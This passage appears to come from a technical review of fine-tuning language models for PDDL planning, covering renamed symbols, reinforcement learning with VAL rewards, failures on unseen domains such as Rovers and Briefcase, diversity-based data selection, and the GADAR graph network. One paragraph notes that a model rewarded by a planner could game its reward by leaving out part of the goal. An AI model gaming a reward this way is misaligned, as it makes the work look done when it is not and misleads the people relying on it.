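The renaming result is rather encouraging. The model couldn't memorise what *a_0* does, because the symbol could stand for a different action in the next problem. It had to work out each symbol's role from the domain file, perhaps helped by the order in which the file lists the actions. The model in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, which saw only ordinary names in training, solved no disguised problems. Training on renamed problems evidently helps a model handle new names, but the model trained this way still couldn't cope with new rules.

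### VAL as the reward

The third variant used reinforcement learning. Its starting point was the short-notation model after one pass of ordinary training, when it solved 51.9% of the problems. The untrained Qwen model produced too few valid plans to learn from. For each problem, the model wrote three plans, and VAL's verdict determined the reward for each:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 |
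| Every action permitted, but the goal not reached | 0.1 |
| Malformed plan or other failure | 0 |
| An action with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |

The training method, called GRPO, compares each plan with the others for the same problem. If the three plans earn 1, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so training makes the valid plan more likely and the other two less likely. If all three earn the same, the model learns nothing from that problem. (The paper's settings include a "top-k" of 1, which would make the three plans identical. This is probably a misprint, since the model did improve.)

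With this reward, the model doesn't have to imitate one particular solution, and it needs no example plans beyond those used in the first phase. After half a pass, it solved 80.1% of the test problems, and the final version in the table solved 78.1%. Belcamino and colleagues emphasise that this took about half as many passes as ordinary training. But each pass of reinforcement learning took roughly five times as long, so it saved no time, and it used two graphics processors instead of one.

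With reinforcement learning, the model solved 34% of Satellite problems, up from 16% after three passes of ordinary training in the same notation, but its score on Parking fell from 62% to 14%. Parking may have suffered because reinforcement learning started too early. After a single pass in the full notation, the model solved only 10% of Parking problems, and at that rate three attempts all fail 73% of the time. By the same reasoning, though, Satellite should also have done badly.

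A reward from VAL is hard to cheat, because VAL checks the plan against a problem that the model can't change. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate English into PDDL and rewarded it when a classical planner could solve the result. This reward is easier to cheat, because the model writes the PDDL itself and can leave out part of the goal. To discourage this, they also trained the model to judge and repair its own translations. It solved 70.8% of the PlanBench problems on average, and 66.3% counted as both solved and faithful to the original task.

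Zhang and colleagues also report transfer to new tasks. Without further training, their Qwen model solved 48% of a set of trip-planning problems, while GPT-4o solved 8% with a chain-of-thought prompt and 16% when it wrote PDDL for a planner. They don't report how the Qwen model did before training, so it is unclear how much of its success came from training. A classical planner did the search, so the model only had to learn to describe new problems correctly.

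### Permitted actions that lead nowhere

The two unseen domains were Rovers and Briefcase, with 250 problems each. The original model and all three variants failed on every problem. According to Belcamino and colleagues, most of the failed plans used correct PDDL syntax, gave each action the right kinds of objects and rarely broke a precondition. But the plans repeated actions in loops or took steps that got no closer to the goal. In Blocksworld, such a loop would be picking up a block, putting it down and picking it up again.

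These failures differ from GPT-4's early ones, many of which broke the domain's rules. The fine-tuned model had learned something general about which actions a domain file permits, but not how to choose useful ones.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* found the same split with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on eight domains. It solved 99.3% of similar new problems and none in the two unseen domains, Hanoi and Storage. The researchers tried several additions to the training, and some made the plans for the unseen domains far more likely to be executable:

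| Training | Executable plans | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Problems and plans only | 20.1% | 0% |
| Rules and facts in shuffled order | 75.5% | 0% |
| Shuffled order, plus each action's preconditions and effects written out | 100% | 0% |
| Shuffled order, plus the goal and the number of remaining steps written out | 53.4% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.0% | 12.5% |

In the third row, every plan obeyed the rules but none reached its goal. The paper describes reinforcement learning as the only strategy that improved validity on unfamiliar problems, but the model that repeatedly restated its goal also solved a few.

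The reinforcement learning used about 160 problems from the eight familiar domains, all with longer plans than those in the original training set. A valid plan scored 1, and an invalid plan got partial credit for its longest unbroken match with a reference plan, so three correct actions in a row out of six scored 0.5. This partial credit may have helped, because VAL's reward in the ten-domain study gave almost nothing for a half-correct plan. The larger model and the longer problems may also have helped. But when the researchers applied the same reinforcement learning to a model they had trained to correct its own mistakes, the model solved no unseen-domain problems.

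A model can choose permitted actions without getting closer to the goal, even in a domain it was trained on. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They trained one version on shortest plans and another on random walks, which are sequences of two to five random permitted actions with the final state as the goal. Both versions reached the goal in at least 97% of new problems of the same size.

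The version trained on shortest plans reached the goal in 59% of the problems with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. With six or more blocks, 51% to 72% of the random-walk version's plans contained only permitted actions, but none reached the goal. This makes sense, since its training goals were never more than five actions away.

Emami and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations to predict whether a proposed action was permitted. The classifiers still worked well on the larger problems, even for the random-walk version, so a model that couldn't reach the goal still contained information about which actions were permitted. The researchers did not test whether the model uses this information when it plans.

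### How far the 0% generalises

The ten-domain model solved none of the 500 problems, so its true success rate on problems like these is very probably below 1%. But the problems come from only two domains, so they are very little evidence about new domains in general. A model that could solve some problems in half of all domains would still have a one-in-four chance of failing completely on two domains chosen at random.

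Rovers is also a hard domain to test on. It was among the domains where the frontier models tested by Corrêa and colleagues did worst, although the problems in that study may have been much larger. Belcamino and colleagues did not train a model on Rovers or Briefcase for comparison. Their model solved only 16% of the Satellite problems after training on that domain, so it might have done poorly on Rovers even after training on 4,000 Rovers examples.

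Model size also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved problems in all eight of its test domains from a prompt alone, so an LLM can plan in varied domains without being fine-tuned on each one. Belcamino and colleagues present the 0% as strong evidence of a gap "in our setting" and do not generalize it to all fine-tuning. Their result does show that a small model can score above 80% on the ten domains it was trained on without learning a method that works on new ones.

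### More examples or more varied ones

Within a domain, a varied training set can replace a larger one. Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024), in *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*, chose their training problems in three steps:

1. They represented each problem's initial state and goal as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations as lines.
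2. They grouped similar graphs into as many clusters as they wanted training examples.
3. They took the problem nearest the centre of each cluster.

Llama-3-8B needed about 20,000 randomly chosen examples to solve 99% of new five-block Blocksworld problems, but only about 7,500 chosen this way. Training time on an A100 graphics processor fell from 40 hours to 15. This may be partly because the chosen examples cover the domain so thoroughly. By the count in the Plansformer section, only about 2,100 five-block problems differ in more than block names, or more if the goal can leave some blocks out.

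Selecting training examples instead of choosing them at random helped most when the training set was small. On a mixture of Blocksworld problems with three to six blocks, GPT-3.5 solved 61.8% after training on 100 random examples and 71.7% after training on 100 selected ones. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 91.9% and 94.9%, respectively.

Training on larger problems also helped. GPT-3.5 solved 34% of the six-block problems after training on 1,000 four-block problems, and 68% after training on 1,000 five-block problems.

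Models fine-tuned on one domain solved very few problems in another. Li and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 200 Blocksworld problems, and it solved 0.3% of the Logistics problems. After training on 400 Logistics problems, it solved 3.1% of the Blocksworld problems. Llama-3 did worse in both directions.

Training on both domains together usually helped slightly. With 400 examples from each, Llama-3 solved 79.6% of the Blocksworld problems, compared with 67.6% when trained on only the 400 Blocksworld examples. But the mixed set was twice as large, so the extra training may explain the gain.

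*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer from much less data. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 problems drawn from a collection with more than 30 types of task, such as timetables, staff rosters and delivery routes. The share of plans that met every requirement rose from 28.9% to 46.9% on TravelPlanner, a separate test, and from 50.9% to 58.4% on ChinaTravel, another travel test. Training on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch helped less, raising the scores to 33.9% and 52.4%.

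These problems are written in ordinary language, and another LLM scores the answers using a checklist rather than VAL. The transfer was also less demanding than from Blocksworld to Rovers. The collection includes travel itineraries, and the model could already solve many of the test problems before fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also found that more training data can make a model worse if the problems are loosely specified. An early set of about 1,000 examples brought no clear gain and made the model worse at following instructions. They suspect that the model earned too much credit for partly correct plans, so they switched to problems with a clearly defined best answer. A better-controlled test, which compared training on two sets of similar size, supports this explanation. The model's average score on three other tests of instruction following rose by 7.1 points with clearly defined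 answers and by 0.8 with looser ones.

None of these studies varied the number of domains while holding the total number of examples fixed. Training on 32,000 examples from a hundred domains instead of ten would be a much better test of whether variety produces transfer. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that ten domains may be too few.

### GADAR: describing symbols by their roles

In *GADAR*, Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) achieved some transfer with far fewer training problems by changing the input to their model, a graph neural network also called GADAR. They trained it on small problems from seven of eight domains, with 125 to 312 problems per domain, and tested it on the eighth, holding out each domain in turn. Every state along a training plan served as an example, so the network had many more examples than problems to learn from.

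An LLM receives names as text and has to learn what they refer to. GADAR's graph leaves out names and describes each predicate by the actions that require, add or delete it. It also links an action that makes a fact true to any action that requires that fact. In Gripper, picking up a ball makes it possible to drop it somewhere else. In Miconic, boarding the lift makes it possible for a passenger to leave it. The names have nothing in common, but the links have the same form, so the network can reuse what it learned in one domain in the other.

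The graph also labels each action with the number of links between it and the goal. In Blocksworld, *stack* gets 0 because it adds the *on* facts that the goal requires, and *pick-up* gets 1 because it provides the *holding* fact that *stack* requires. The ten-domain language model seemed to lack this information when it produced permitted actions that did not lead to the goal.

At each step, the network ranks the possible actions and a program carries out the highest-ranked permitted one. If this leads back to an earlier state, the program can choose a different action. The table shows the percentage of large test problems solved within 500 steps. For the random column, the same program picks permitted actions at random.

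| Domain | Random choice | GADAR, domain not in training | GADAR, domain in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitall | 6.0 | 68.0 | 81.1 |
| Spanner | 13.8 | 29.2 | 47.9 |
| Blocksworld | 0.2 | 23.0 | 74.6 |
| Rovers | 5.2 | 19.6 | 9.0 |
| Miconic | 1.1 | 19.0 | 61.9 |
| Grid | 0.0 | 12.1 | 94.6 |
| Gripper | 0.0 | 6.0 | 94.5 |
| Logistics | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Average | 3.3 | 22.6 | 58.3 |

GADAR beat random choice in every unseen domain, though often not by much. Without Visitall, which raises the average considerably, GADAR solved 16% of problems and random choice 3%. A version without the links between actions and goal information solved only 0.6% on average, even though its graph contained all the domain's rules. A version that identified predicates and actions by name solved 58.9% in familiar domains and none in unseen ones, much like the fine-tuned LLMs.

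Mangannavar and colleagues also wanted to rule out that GADAR simply takes any action that immediately achieves part of the goal. They describe a test in Visitall and draw a conclusion from it, but the paper has a dash instead of the result.

GADAR has guarantees that an LLM lacks. Renaming the symbols cannot change its decisions, and the program never carries out a forbidden action, so any plan that reaches the goal is valid. GADAR may still fail to find a plan, and it can't work from a description in ordinary language.

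Comparing GADAR's 22.6% directly with the ten-domain model's 0% is also unfair, because only GADAR had the program's help. The ten-domain model's plans mostly obeyed the rules but often looped, and GADAR's program is designed to interrupt loops. The same help might have raised the ten-domain model's score above zero, but Belcamino and colleagues did not try it.

Ignoring names lowers GADAR's success rate in Logistics. Loading a package into a truck and loading it into an aeroplane have the same structure apart from the type of vehicle, so GADAR has difficulty telling them apart, although only one may be useful at a given moment. It solved only 2.7% of the Logistics problems even when Logistics was among its training domains, while the version that used names solved 18.6%.
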